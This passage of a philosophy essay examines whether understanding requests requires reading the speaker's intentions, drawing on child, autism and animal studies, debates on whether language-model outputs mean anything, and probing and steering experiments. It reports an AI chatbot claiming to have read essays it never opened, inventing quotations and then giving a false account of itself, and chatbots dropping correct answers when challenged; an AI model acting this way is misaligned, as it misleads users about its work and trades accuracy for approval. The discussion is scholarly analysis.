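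An intentionalist has two replies. First, Carston suggests that hearers may have a separate system for communicative behaviour, which would let them recover intentions without using the general mindreading network. Second, separate networks can exchange information quickly. *Meaning as mentalization* discusses the N400, an electrical response that is larger when a word is hard to fit into its context. In some experiments, it also appears when a sentence makes sense to the participant but wouldn't to somebody listening alongside them. Other people's minds can therefore affect how we process even the meanings of words. But the other person here is a fellow listener, so the effect isn't evidence that we recover the *speaker's* intentions.

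### Three-year-olds

Millikan argues that young children understand speech without using concepts of beliefs, desires and intentions. Three-year-olds speak fairly well and can do many of the things people tell them to, but most fail a standard test of whether they can represent a false belief. In the test, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When asked where Sally will look for the toy, most three-year-olds point to the box. Millikan infers that they don't yet have these concepts. She thinks they can still notice what a speaker is attending to and trying to do, much as cats and dogs recognise one another's goals.

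The step from beliefs to intentions is too quick, because a child might see that a parent wants the cup on the table without being able to represent a mistaken belief about where it is. But the communicative intention Grice described is more complicated than a want, since the parent also has to intend the child to recognise that very intention. A child who can't keep track of Sally's mistake seems unlikely to be able to represent such an intention. Millikan's argument therefore has some force against Grice's full account, but much less against the idea that children understand requests by seeing what speakers want.

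Jacob replies that three-year-olds fail for other reasons. To pass, they have to understand the experimenter's question, select Sally's belief rather than their own, and resist pointing to where they know the toy is. He and two colleagues have also suggested that children want to help Sally, so they take "Where will Sally look?" to mean "Where *should* Sally look?"

His main evidence comes from tests that don't ask the child anything. In one, 15-month-olds looked longer when someone reached for a toy somewhere other than where she believed it was. In another, 25-month-olds looked ahead to the empty container where a mistaken person would expect to find her toy. To rule out the possibility that these children had merely learned to associate a person, a toy and a place, Senju and colleagues (2011) let 18-month-olds try on either an opaque blindfold or a trick one that they could see through.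 All the children then watched the same scene, in which a puppet removed a woman's toy while she was wearing a blindfold. Only those who had tried the opaque blindfold expected her to look for the toy in the empty container.

Since Jacob wrote this in 2015, some of the infant findings have proved hard to repeat. Kampis and colleagues (2021), whose team included two of the scientists who first reported the result with 25-month-olds, tried to reproduce it in two laboratories and couldn't. Other groups have had similar trouble with related tests. Infants may still be able to track false beliefs, but these tests are no longer secure evidence that they can, whereas the failure of three-year-olds on the Sally test is very well established.

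Even a reliable result wouldn't settle how infants do it. Butterfill and Apperly, in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, describe someone who can track other people's beliefs, within limits, without representing them as beliefs. Roughly, this person keeps a record of where others last encountered each thing and expects them to act as if it is still there. That would be enough to predict where Sally will look. It would also do for the assistant who saw the cleaner swap the trays, but not for one who has to allow for what the user has read in a message or worked out.

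### Switching on a light with your forehead

Jacob also uses an experiment on imitation by Gergely and colleagues (2002). An adult got the attention of 14-month-olds by looking into their eyes and talking to them, said she was cold, and put a blanket round her shoulders. She then switched on a light box by pressing it with her forehead. 69% of the infants copied this when her hands had been free, but when she had needed them to hold the blanket, only 21% did, and most of the others used their hands.

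On Jacob's reading, the infants understood that the adult was trying to teach them something, and since she used her head when her hands were free, they concluded that using the head was part of the lesson. He adds that the difference disappears when the adult gives no sign of addressing the infant. To explain how a baby could recognise something as complex as a communicative intention, Jacob favours the psychologist Gergely Csibra's proposal that eye contact and baby talk act as a code for the presence of such an intention, which leaves the infant little to infer.

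Critics have offered simpler explanations of the imitation. Paulus and colleagues (2011) argued that infants copy movements they can match with their own bodies. An infant has to lean on both hands to touch a box with its forehead, and the adult with free hands also had hers on the table. Beisert and colleagues (2012) argued that the blanket distracted infants, and found that the difference disappeared once they were used to it. The original study's groups were also small, with 13 and 14 infants.

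If Csibra is right about eye contact, his proposal may support Millikan's view more than Jacob's. An infant who responds to a signal that normally accompanies teaching has learned, or inherited, a way of telling when to pay attention. The signal may exist because adults have communicative intentions, but the infant doesn't need to represent those intentions, just as the child in Millikan's house can hear that the power has returned without knowing about the dehumidifier.

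Older children do take account of what speakers can see. *Evidence of Perspective-Taking Constraints in Children's On-Line Reference Resolution* found that when 5- and 6-year-olds were interpreting a partner's words, they were sensitive to which objects both of them could see. Most children pass the Sally test by that age, so the result doesn't show what younger children rely on.

### Requests to autistic children and adults

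Many autistic people find explicit mindreading tests difficult. If understanding requests depended on mindreading, they should have trouble with requests too, especially indirect ones. Mikhail Kissine and colleagues tested this in two studies. In *Compliance with requests by children with autism* (2012), they filmed ten autistic children in everyday situations and sorted the requests by grammatical form. The children complied with most requests of every form, and about as often with statements and questions as with imperatives.

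The second study, *Children with Autism Understand Indirect Speech Acts* (2015), controlled for the possibility that the children had learned to treat anything an adult said to them as a request. An adult used a statement to get 15 autistic children, aged 7 to 12, to put a piece of clothing on a Mr Potato Head toy, and they did so. When they later heard the same sentence as a comment on a picture, they did not dress the toy. A comparison group of 20 non-autistic children, aged about three, had some difficulty with the indirect instruction.

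Gibbs (1999), in *Intentions in the Experience of Meaning*, claims that recovering communicative intentions is essential to understanding. In his example, a flatmate says "The cat is on the mat" and he takes her to mean that he should let the cat out. Kissine's results show how somebody could understand such a remark without recovering the speaker's intention. A remark about a toy's clothes bears on what to do next when you are dressing the toy, but not when you are both looking at a picture. A child can tell these situations apart by keeping track of the shared activity. We can't conclude that the children did no mindreading, because they could have some ability to mindread and still find the tests difficult. But if indirect requests and mindreading tests required the same skill to the same extent, it would be surprising that the children did so much better with the requests.

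Research with adults supports the same conclusion. Deliens and colleagues (2018) reported that autistic adults understood indirect requests about as well as other adults, but had more trouble with irony. Irony is a more direct test of mindreading because the hearer has to recognise that the speaker doesn't believe what they are literally saying.

Autistic and non-autistic adults also performed similarly on a computer version of the director task, in an experiment by Santiesteban and colleagues (2015) that Rubio-Fernández describes. Both groups did about as well when a picture of a camera replaced the picture of a director. Santiesteban and colleagues conclude that people use mindreading sparingly, in experiments and in everyday life. Rubio-Fernández objects that a drawing of a person has no more of a mind than a camera, so participants had no mental states to consider unless they pretended.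 That seems right, and it limits what we can infer from the result about conversations with people. But the experiment shows that people can follow instructions that depend on a point of view even when nobody occupies it.

### Kanzi and the dogs

In *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child* (1993), Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave 660 spoken requests to Kanzi, an eight-year-old bonobo, and Alia, a two-year-old girl. Many of the requests were odd, such as to make a toy dog bite a toy snake, so that neither could rely on habit. On many trials, the speaker stood behind a one-way mirror to avoid giving hints by looking or pointing. Kanzi carried out about seven in ten of the requests correctly, and Alia about two in three.

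Kanzi evidently understood a good deal of English, and the mirror makes it hard to say that he was just following people's eyes. This doesn't show that he understood without any mindreading. According to Jacob, other primates can recognise what somebody is trying to do, and in competitive situations they can tell whether a rival has seen where the food is. Kanzi may have brought such abilities to his lessons. But we have no evidence that apes represent intentions as complex as those Grice described, and Kanzi did slightly better than a child on requests he was hearing for the first time.

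Dogs can learn to fetch objects by name. Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004) tested Rico, a border collie whose owners said he knew the names of about 200 objects, and he fetched 37 of 40 correctly with nobody in sight to guide him. They then put an unfamiliar object among familiar ones and asked for it by a word he had never heard. He brought the new object in seven of ten sessions. A person might reason that if the speaker had wanted a familiar toy, she would have used its name. Rico could have succeeded with a simpler rule, that new words go with things that don't have a name yet, or even with a preference for new toys when no familiar word applied.

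Another experiment with dogs resembles the director task. Kaminski and colleagues (2009) placed a toy on the dog's side of each of two barriers, one transparent and one opaque, so that a person on the other side could see only one toy. When the person said "Bring it here!", dogs tended to go for the toy she could see. This preference was weaker when she had her back turned or sat on the dog's side. In a follow-up, however, dogs did not take into account what the person had seen a moment earlier. They seem to have been responding to where she was looking rather than keeping track of what she knew.

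Dogs also respond to signs that somebody is addressing them. Jacob cites an experiment in which an adult repeatedly hides a toy in one place and then, in full view, hides it in another. Ten-month-old babies often keep searching in the first place, but they make this mistake less often when the adult stops making eye contact and talking to them. Jacob takes this as evidence that babies interpret the game as a lesson. Topál and colleagues (2009) found the same pattern in dogs, but not in wolves raised by people. Few people would say that the dogs recognised an intention to make an intention known. If dogs can behave this way without recognising such an intention, the same behaviour in babies doesn't show that babies recognise one.

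### When the words don't fit

In most of these tasks, the hearer can succeed without considering the speaker's mind. Rubio-Fernández designed one in which the speaker's choice of words would give the hearer a reason to consider it. Pairs of volunteers sat at separate computers, each with a grid of four cells. One person, the director, gave instructions, and the other, the follower, clicked on objects. The experimenter had told them both that the director's grey cell was always empty. But in some later trials the computer secretly moved the director's grey cell, so that the director could see the object in the follower's grey cell. If the follower had an orange fish in a white cell and a blue fish in the grey one, the director would now ask for "the orange fish". Mentioning the colour would be strange if the director could see only one fish, as the follower had been led to believe.

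All 21 followers clicked on the right objects. Afterwards, 16 of them said they had suspected that the director could sometimes see into the grey cell, and could give examples. Four had noticed nothing and said they had tried to ignore the grey cell. These four followed the instructions as accurately as the others without thinking about what the director knew. The questionnaire asked directly about the suspicion, which may have encouraged some people to agree, but it first asked whether they had noticed anything peculiar.

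Sean Trott and Benjamin Bergen (2019) studied hints, which earlier seemed the hardest kind of request to explain without mindreading. In *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension*, adults read stories in which somebody says, for example, "It's cold in here" in a room where the heating is broken. The words and the room are the same in both versions of the story, and only the speaker's knowledge of the broken heating differs. A speaker who doesn't know about it may well be asking for the heating to be turned on, while one who does is probably just complaining. Readers tended to take this into account, and those who did better on a separate test of mindreading did so more.

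So mindreading, which mattered little for Kissine's indirect requests, does matter for these, apparently because nothing in the activity settles what the speaker wants. People seem to add mindreading when the words, the surroundings and the routine leave the matter open or point in different directions, though they don't always succeed. Barr et al. (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, distinguish cases in which one person merely lacks information from cases in which two people believe incompatible things, and found that incompatible beliefs interfere with understanding in real time. The user who points confidently at the wrong tray and the assistant who saw the swap have incompatible beliefs of this kind, and even someone who is good at mindreading may need a moment, or need to ask a question, to understand the request correctly.

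## Whether a language model can take part in a linguistic practice

Suppose a user sends the instruction "Archive the old drafts" to a program built on a language model. The instruction means the same as it would if the user had sent it to a colleague. The user is a person who wants particular drafts archived, shares the conventions of English with other people, and uses words that earlier speakers have used to get files moved. Whichever of these facts gives an instruction its meaning, this instruction keeps its meaning when the recipient is a program, just as a letter in English does when it reaches somebody who reads only Swahili.

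It is less clear whether the program can be a hearer, and whether its replies mean anything. If the reply is "Do you mean the budget drafts?", the user will take it as a question about the budget drafts, but it is one only if the words mean something when a program produces them. Philosophers have written more about the replies, because most theories of meaning are about speakers, but their arguments are also relevant to hearing. Many argue that the replies are meaningless because nothing in the model connects words with the things they are about. If so, the model couldn't understand the user's words either.

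The arguments depend partly on how developers make these models. A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers called a vector. In *pre-training*, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal settings, or weights, to make the right token more probable. Developers then usually *fine-tune* the model by training it further for particular purposes. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

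### The argument that a model's words mean nothing

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. Their first cases involve ambiguous words. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal, but everybody else can see that it is sports equipment. Her listeners will naturally take her to mean the equipment, and on that interpretation the sentence is true. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat the sentence is about, even when no sensible listener would interpret it that way.

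Hattiangadi and Schoubye use another example to extend the point to all words. In Canada a "boot" is something you wear, but in Britain it can also be the luggage space of a car. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. Words are only sounds or shapes, and infinitely many possible languages would give them other meanings. Conventions give words the meanings they have, but something has to connect the speaker with one set of conventions rather than another. They think this takes beliefs about what the words mean and an intention to express something with them. Without these, the word "archive" is like a trail that an ant has accidentally left in the sand. A reader can pretend that a competent speaker wrote it, and so give it what they call *ersatz* meaning. They think users do the same with what chatbots write.

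The attitudes Hattiangadi and Schoubye require need not be conscious. Sita has one concept of the animal and another of the equipment, and her implicit intention to talk about the animal consists in her animal concept leading her to say "bat". They think a language model has nothing comparable, because it represents "bat" by the same vector in either sense and its training concerns only which tokens follow which. They add that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it marks the data as language.

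Their claim about vectors is true only of the model's starting point. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that the network then replaces each word's vector with one that depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different vectors in texts about rivers and texts about money. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite studies in which models drew quite fine distinctions between senses of words. A model may therefore have internal states that do some of what Sita's two concepts do, but it doesn't follow that these states are about animals or sports equipment.

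Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a thought experiment to argue that language models respond to the statistical patterns in texts and not to what the texts mean. In it, a community speaks English\*, which has the grammar of English but assigns very different meanings to its sentences. If the community's texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have exactly the same weights as one trained on English. It is hard to imagine people whose texts match ours so closely while they talk about entirely different things. But even if such people are possible, the example shows only that the weights alone don't determine what the words mean. The two models would still have different histories, and Millikan's account bases proper functions on history.

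The boot example is also weaker than it looks. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car among Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand. If the surroundings leave only one convention available, she doesn't need an intention to select one. She must still be using a language, which the ant is not, and the dispute is about whether using a language requires an intention.

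### Words from an existing language

Stone and Stojnić think that a speaker can use a word with its ordinary meaning without intending to use that word, and their evidence comes from slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant who wants to say that cats belong to the family felidae, but says "rats", has said something false and loses the point. "Rats" keeps its usual meaning even though the contestant never intended to use it. On their account, the word somebody has used depends on which item their mental vocabulary supplied, and its meaning depends on that item's history. The "racket" used in tennis goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the "racket" that neighbours make is a separate English word that imitates a noise. A model that has learned to keep the two apart selects one of them when it produces "racket", unlike a wave that leaves the same letters in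 the sand, and so the model produces an English word with its ordinary meaning.

They also give an example with an instruction. A doctor wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at six. He looks at his watch, which has stopped at four, points to Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But it is five, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, so the nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven. Stone and Stojnić say that the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the instruction, although the doctor had something else in mind. If meaning had to match intention too closely, the doctor's words would have meant nothing, which neither of them would accept.

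These cases show that words can have a meaning their speaker didn't intend. But the doctor and the contestant both intended to speak English, so the cases don't show that words can have a meaning when nobody intended anything. An intentionalist could say that meaning requires only a general intention to speak the language.

However, the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Stone and Stojnić can explain Sita's false statement by saying that she selected the word for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that her concept of the animal led her to use the word, and they call this an implicit intention. Both explanations describe a process inside Sita that leads to one word and not the other. If a model had an internal state that represented the animal and led to the word "bat", it would seem to have an implicit intention in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's sense. So the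 disagreement is about whether anything inside a model represents animals, drafts or folders.

A further problem is that even a fluent speaker's sentence may leave open what words like "it" and "tall" refer to. Stone and Stojnić answer that rules of language settle this. In one of their examples, somebody says, "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Listeners hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", although it is obvious who the speaker had in mind. The example is good evidence that rules sometimes override intentions, but it doesn't show that rules always supply an answer. A program that follows instructions doesn't need them to. When it replies "I have archived them", "them" refers to whatever the user was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye set aside such cases, in which a model's words piggyback on the user's.

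Grindrod describes this kind of dependence using a distinction from the philosopher Gareth Evans. The *producers* of a name's use deal with the thing it names and can add new information about it. *Consumers* rely on information that the producers have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we still use it to talk about Aristotle. For Grindrod, language models are consumers of every name. Evans thought that someone using a name must intend to join an existing practice of using it, but Grindrod drops this requirement. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that models inherit the results of other people's contact with the world and lack the capacity for such contact themselves. That may be true, but it doesn't stop consumers from referring to things.

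Grindrod also applies Millikan's account, on which a word has its meaning because people have kept reproducing it for what it does. A model produces "archive" where it does because people have used the word there for a purpose, and this is not true of the ant. Grindrod thinks it isn't true either of a very simple program that always adds the word that most often follows the previous one. But that program also writes "drafts" after "old" only because people have found a use for that phrase, so it is hard to draw the line there. It may be better to accept that meaningful words are easy to produce. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green describes uttering the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" while knowing its grammar but not its meaning. The words still mean that the dog is barking, and they are true if it is.

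Green's example makes it plausible that a model's replies have a meaning. But this is little evidence of how well the model understands what is said to it, because somebody who can utter "Mbwa anabweka" in this way wouldn't know what to do with an order in Swahili.

### What training selects for

On Millikan's account, hearers keep complying with imperatives because doing so benefits them often enough. A model presumably gains nothing from archiving drafts. But training can take the place of the benefit, since it strengthens whatever in the model led to good responses and weakens whatever led to bad ones. Whether it does depends on which effects count as good.

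Philosophers have also asked whether the states inside a model can represent things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first circulated in 2023, final version 2026) that they can. On their account, a state represents something if it carries information about it, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information. They think text supplies the information, because the world has shaped what people write. A model's distance from the things described need not matter. The 2023 version points out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think and talk about it.

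Training a model to predict text may sometimes supply the selection as well. A network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed internal states that track the position on the board, apparently because this helped it predict legal moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider fine-tuning a clearer case. If raters prefer true answers, training will keep the states that help produce them, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. They don't claim that a model with such states understands anything.

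We can extend their argument from statements to instructions. Pre-training doesn't particularly favour compliance. In ordinary text, an order may come before an excuse, a refusal or another order, and a model that only predicts text should produce all of these. Fine-tuning changes this because raters prefer answers that comply with the request. The model then complies with imperatives because earlier compliant responses satisfied raters. This is very close to Millikan's suggestion that pleasing the speaker is usually reward enough for a hearer. It also fits her test for a cooperative response, which is that it has the function of completing what the speaker began.

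Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly marginal procedure like fine-tuning could make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since models were already impressive without fine-tuning. The objection has some force against the claim about representation but less here, because a disposition to carry out requests is the sort of thing fine-tuning adds. Coelho Mollo and Millière also report that fine-tuning has become more central to what models can do since the first version of their paper.

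A more serious problem is that raters may reward what merely looks like compliance. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help her choose some to send to a literary agent. It called the first piece "stunning" without having opened it. When she asked whether it was reading the essays, it replied that it was reading every word, and then quoted lines she hadn't written. If raters can't tell whether a program has read an essay, training may select for claiming to have read it rather than for reading it. In Millikan's terms, the response would then have the function of winning approval, and complying would be only one way to do that.

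This is a fault in one kind of training, and developers can reduce it by checking results. If the reward depends on whether the right files end up in the archive, training selects for getting them there. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, words and movements. Training preserves at least some of the states inside these models because they help bring about a certain result in the world.

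Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the comparison with living things altogether. A frog that shoots its tongue out at shadows goes hungry, so natural selection favors frogs that detect flies, whereas a language model's training selects for suitable text. Raters have contact with the world, but the model receives only their verdicts on pieces of writing, so its connection with the world derives from theirs. Cojocariu argues that theories like Millikan's gained their credibility from animals whose own survival was at stake, and that they don't explain meaning in a system that has nothing at stake.

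The objection is plausible for a word like "hot", which a child learns partly by getting burnt, but a new employee learns "archive" from colleagues, who approve when the right files move and complain when they don't. A response to this word is correct if it does what people in the office count as archiving, so their verdicts are not a poor substitute for more direct contact with the facts. Cojocariu is right that the employee already knew about files and folders from handling them. This may make employees more reliable than models in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show that training by approval can't give a response its function.

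### Can a model be party to a convention?

Lewis's definition of convention is harder for a model to satisfy than Millikan's because it requires mutual expectations and preferences, and it is doubtful that a model prefers anything in the relevant sense. Stone and Stojnić accept that, on the standard view, taking part in a convention requires intentional coordination, and they don't claim that chatbots coordinate in this way. They say it is enough for chatbots to act *in accord* with the conventions. Similarly, a chess program makes moves in the game without intending to follow the rules.

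Lewis's horses learn to respond to their riders' convention without being party to it, which suggests that a hearer can do the same. If users share the convention, a model can respond to "Archive the old drafts" in this way. Unlike a horse, which can't respond to a call it has never heard, a model can respond to countless new sentences built from familiar parts. In this respect it is more like a speaker of English.

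For Millikan, a convention requires only that people reproduce a pattern partly because of the weight of precedent. A language model meets this requirement almost literally, because training adjusts it to precedents. If her definition is right, the concept of convention does not exclude models. A model fits Lewis's account even less well than Burge's isolated villagers do, since we can describe how it conforms without attributing to it any expectations about other people.

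The difference between the two definitions matters in practice when a convention is new. Suppose the user starts calling the drafts that the treasurer rejected "the orphans". A colleague would soon do the same, and each would come to rely on the other to use the name that way. Models can learn new pairings of this kind from examples. In an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Patel and Pavlick showed models small grids of text characters and a few examples of how words such as "left" and "north" matched positions in them. The largest model, GPT-3, could then apply the words to grids it hadn't seen, even rotated ones.

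This learning doesn't change the model's weights, so it normally lasts only while the examples remain in the text the model is processing. If the user later opens a new conversation and types "Archive the orphans", the model may have no precedent to follow unless the program has saved one. An employee with a very bad memory would have the same difficulty. But while the conversation lasts, the user and the model can have a small convention in Millikan's sense.

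A partner in a convention not only responds to a new name but also keeps using it. If the model's replies switch between "the orphans", "the returned files" and "the rejected versions", the user has to work out each time whether these are the same drafts. On Lewis's account, people usually avoid this because each person wants their words to match what the other expects. A model without such a preference could still be consistent, since a name that has already appeared in a conversation is likely to appear again. But whether it is consistent depends on what its training rewarded, and a rater who judges one reply at a time may not notice that the name has changed.

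### Training a pupil

Fine-tuning has much in common with the training Wittgenstein describes. The builder's assistant learns to bring a slab by trying and being corrected, and nobody first explains to him what the builder intends. Similarly, raters prefer some of the model's responses to others without telling it what a request means, and training on those preferences changes how it responds next time.

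Unlike a language model, the builder's assistant is trained at a building site. Grindrod notes that Wittgenstein includes what people do along with talking in the use of words, so a collection of text is an impoverished record of use. "Slab!" has its place among builders who carry slabs. A program that can only produce text has no corresponding place in the office, since it can at most write about archiving. But if a program can open folders and move files, "Archive the old drafts" can play the same part in its work as in a colleague's.

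A practice can also change after a model is trained. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who bring a language model trained on Earth. Gravity is much weaker there, so the settlers gradually come to use "heavy" and "light" differently. Going outside without protection is deadly, but the model may still recommend stepping out for fresh air. Its associations will change only when someone trains it on text the settlers have written. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model was never connected with the world, only with text about it.

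The example seems to show only that a model usually has to learn about the settlers' situation again in each conversation to take part in their practice. A visitor who has just arrived from Earth might also talk about fresh air, and we wouldn't conclude that the visitor's words had never been about air. But the visitor would learn from a first look at an airlock, without waiting for anybody to write about it. A model can adjust if the settlers describe their situation in the conversation, or if it receives readings from the airlock, but until somebody retrains it, that adjustment usually ends with the conversation.

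In one sense, a user can easily correct a model as a teacher corrects a pupil. If the user says, "No, archive the drafts and leave the minutes", the model will often fix its mistake. But a pupil has to respond to the mistake itself, not merely to the teacher's displeasure. Suppose a pupil who is adding 2 writes 1002 after 1000, which is correct, but changes it to 1004 when the teacher frowns. The pupil has responded to criticism without showing any grasp of the rule.

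Models have often behaved like this pupil. According to a 2024 study that Stone and Stojnić cite, many chatbots frequently replaced correct answers with inaccurate ones when users challenged them. In Guinzburg's conversation, ChatGPT eventually agreed that she was right to be frustrated and promised an honest account of what had happened. That account was also false, because it implied that it had read some of the essays. Stone and Stojnić trace such behaviour to training on raters' preferences, because people often prefer an answer that supports their mistake to one that corrects it. If that is the cause, different training could reduce the behaviour, and nothing suggests that every model must have this fault.

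Brandom's idea that each participant keeps score of everybody's commitments explains why the fault matters. An assistant that always changes its score to match the user's is not keeping score. If the user asks for all the old drafts to be archived, and later complains that the chair's draft is in the archive, a good assistant should be able to reply that the instruction covered that draft, and then move it back.

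## Whether language models represent and use the intentions of their users

An assistant could keep score of an instruction by tracking only what people have said and what has happened to the files. It would know that "all the old drafts" covered the chair's draft without considering what the user had in mind. Whether language models go further than this is an empirical question, and there are three main possibilities:

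1. *The mapping hypothesis.* The model gets from the wording and context of a request to a response, and nothing inside it represents what the user intends.
2. *The intention hypothesis.* The model represents what the user intends, and this representation guides the response.
3. *The unused-intention hypothesis.* The model represents what the user intends, but the representation often has no effect on the response.

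A model could respond correctly to most requests under any of these hypotheses, so success alone doesn't decide between them. The mapping hypothesis predicts more errors when the wording is unusual, or when the right response depends on an unusual fact about what the user believes, because training will have included fewer similar cases. The intention hypothesis predicts that the model will handle both, and that changing its internal representation of the intention will change its response to match. The unused-intention hypothesis predicts that we should sometimes find the right intention represented inside a model, or get the model to state it, when its response ignores that intention.

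Most of the evidence isn't about communicative intentions in Grice's sense. Researchers also use "intent" for users' wishes and further goals, and many of the best experiments are about beliefs.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Early experiments cast doubt on whether models used the meaning of their instructions. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, gave models pairs of sentences and tested whether they could tell if the first implied the second. Good prompts contained that question. Misleading prompts contained a different one, such as whether the first sentence was sports news, and irrelevant prompts only put a remark about cooking bonito flakes between the two sentences. Models that learned from a few examples learned as fast with irrelevant prompts as with good ones, and often as fast with some of the misleading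 ones. This was true even of GPT-3, the largest model in the study. Without any examples, T0++, which had trained on an especially wide range of tasks, responded differently to each kind of prompt but still did suspiciously well with the bad ones.

This is weaker evidence for a crude version of the mapping hypothesis than it looks. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave similar prompts to paid online workers, who also ignored the bonito flakes and judged whether one sentence implied the other, so doing this is no sign of misunderstanding. But when a prompt clearly asked for something else, people did what it asked, while T0++ and another model, Flan-T5, tended to go on judging implication. GPT-4 behaved more like the people, but when the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it still judged implication every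 time.

Models up to GPT-4o had trouble with another kind of distraction. *Find the Intention of Instruction* (2024) gave models an instruction that contained several candidate instructions to choose among, and most models often carried out a candidate instead of choosing. They seem to have been somewhat inclined to follow an imperative in the text, whatever the user was using it for.

Models also need surprisingly little training to follow instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on about a thousand good responses without showing them the instructions that the responses answered. In head-to-head comparisons, a Llama-2 model trained this way beat one trained on instructions and responses together 43% of the time, against 2% for a model with no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only on poems gave a win rate of 23%, and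 the resulting model would still write a recipe when asked for one. Combining the original model with three handwritten rules gave 24% without any fine-tuning. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the response, discourage repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 words.

Fine-tuning contributes less to a model's tendency to follow instructions than one might think. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2 assigned a higher probability to the right response to an instruction than to a response to a different instruction about 80% of the time, and instruction tuning did not improve this. Apparently the model had learned in pre-training which responses go with which instructions, and only had to become more likely to produce responses of the right general kind.

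Three rules that don't mention users can't have taught the model anything about users' intentions. But people write most requests because they want something, so the model might have learned to represent their intentions while learning to predict what they write. To find out, we have to examine the model's internal states.

### Steering explicit instructions

A language model processes text through a series of *layers*, each of which updates the vectors for the tokens. Researchers call these vectors *activations*. *Steering* means changing what a model does by adding a chosen direction to its activations.

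Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, found such directions for explicit instructions about the form of a response. They took N requests, such as one for facts about the footballer Lionel Messi, and ran each through a model with and without an added instruction, such as to answer in the data format JSON. Let **x**ᵢ be the activation vector at the last token of request *i* without the instruction, at some layer, and **x**ᵢ⁺ the vector with it. The average difference is

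**v** = (1/N) Σ (**x**ᵢ⁺ − **x**ᵢ),

and dividing **v** by its length gives a direction **u**. To steer a new request whose vector is **x**′, they add *c***u**, where

*c* = *z* − **x**′·**u**

and *z* is the average of **x**ᵢ⁺·**u**. This moves the new vector just as far along **u** as vectors usually are when the instruction is present.

When the prompt contained no instruction about format, four small models produced the intended format by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt contained the instruction, the models followed it 60% to 90% of the time, and steering noticeably improved the results for two of the four. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports that many steering methods make the text worse when the steering is too strong.

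These models have an internal state that carries part of what an instruction says to do, and the state can make them do it even when nobody has given the instruction. That fits the idea that a hearer can grasp what would satisfy an instruction without thinking about the speaker. But the state may be simpler than a grasp of the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues found that the JSON direction makes brackets and the word "JSON" more likely, so it may represent only what the output will look like.

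### One message, two wishes

An explicit instruction is a poor test of whether models represent intentions, because the words already say what the user wants. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) used messages that end in the same words but express different wishes. In each message, the sender shows the model something they made and ends with words such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Some senders want recognition and begin with something like "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one." Others want an evaluation and might begin, "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish."

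Kwon wrote eight openings for each wish, combined them with 60 objects, and ran 120 messages through Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Kwon's probe used the activations just before the model started its reply. Kwon trained it on messages with seven of the eight pairs of openings and tested it on messages with the eighth. Its accuracy was 1.00 at the best layer. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.48, which is about chance, so shared vocabulary can't explain the probe's success. The probe scored only 0.74 at an early layer, which suggests that the distinction develops gradually across the model's layers.

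The same method scored 0.99 in the base versions of two models, which had only been pre-trained. It also worked when the sender never stated the wish. For example, a sender who says the birdhouse is a birthday present for their mother probably wants appreciation, while one who says it is going in their portfolio probably wants criticism. Across six models, the probe distinguished these cases with an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.95, compared with 0.65 for counting words.

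Kwon checked two other explanations. The probe might only have detected requests, since the evaluation messages contained one and the recognition messages didn't. So Kwon wrote recognition messages that asked the model to celebrate and give no notes. The probe still reached at least 0.95 in each of four models, although counting words now scored 0.69. The probe might also have detected warmth, since birthday presents are a warmer subject than portfolios. When Kwon trained it on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, it scored between 0.63 and 0.83. The lower figure isn't far above chance, so warmth may account for some of the result with implied wishes.

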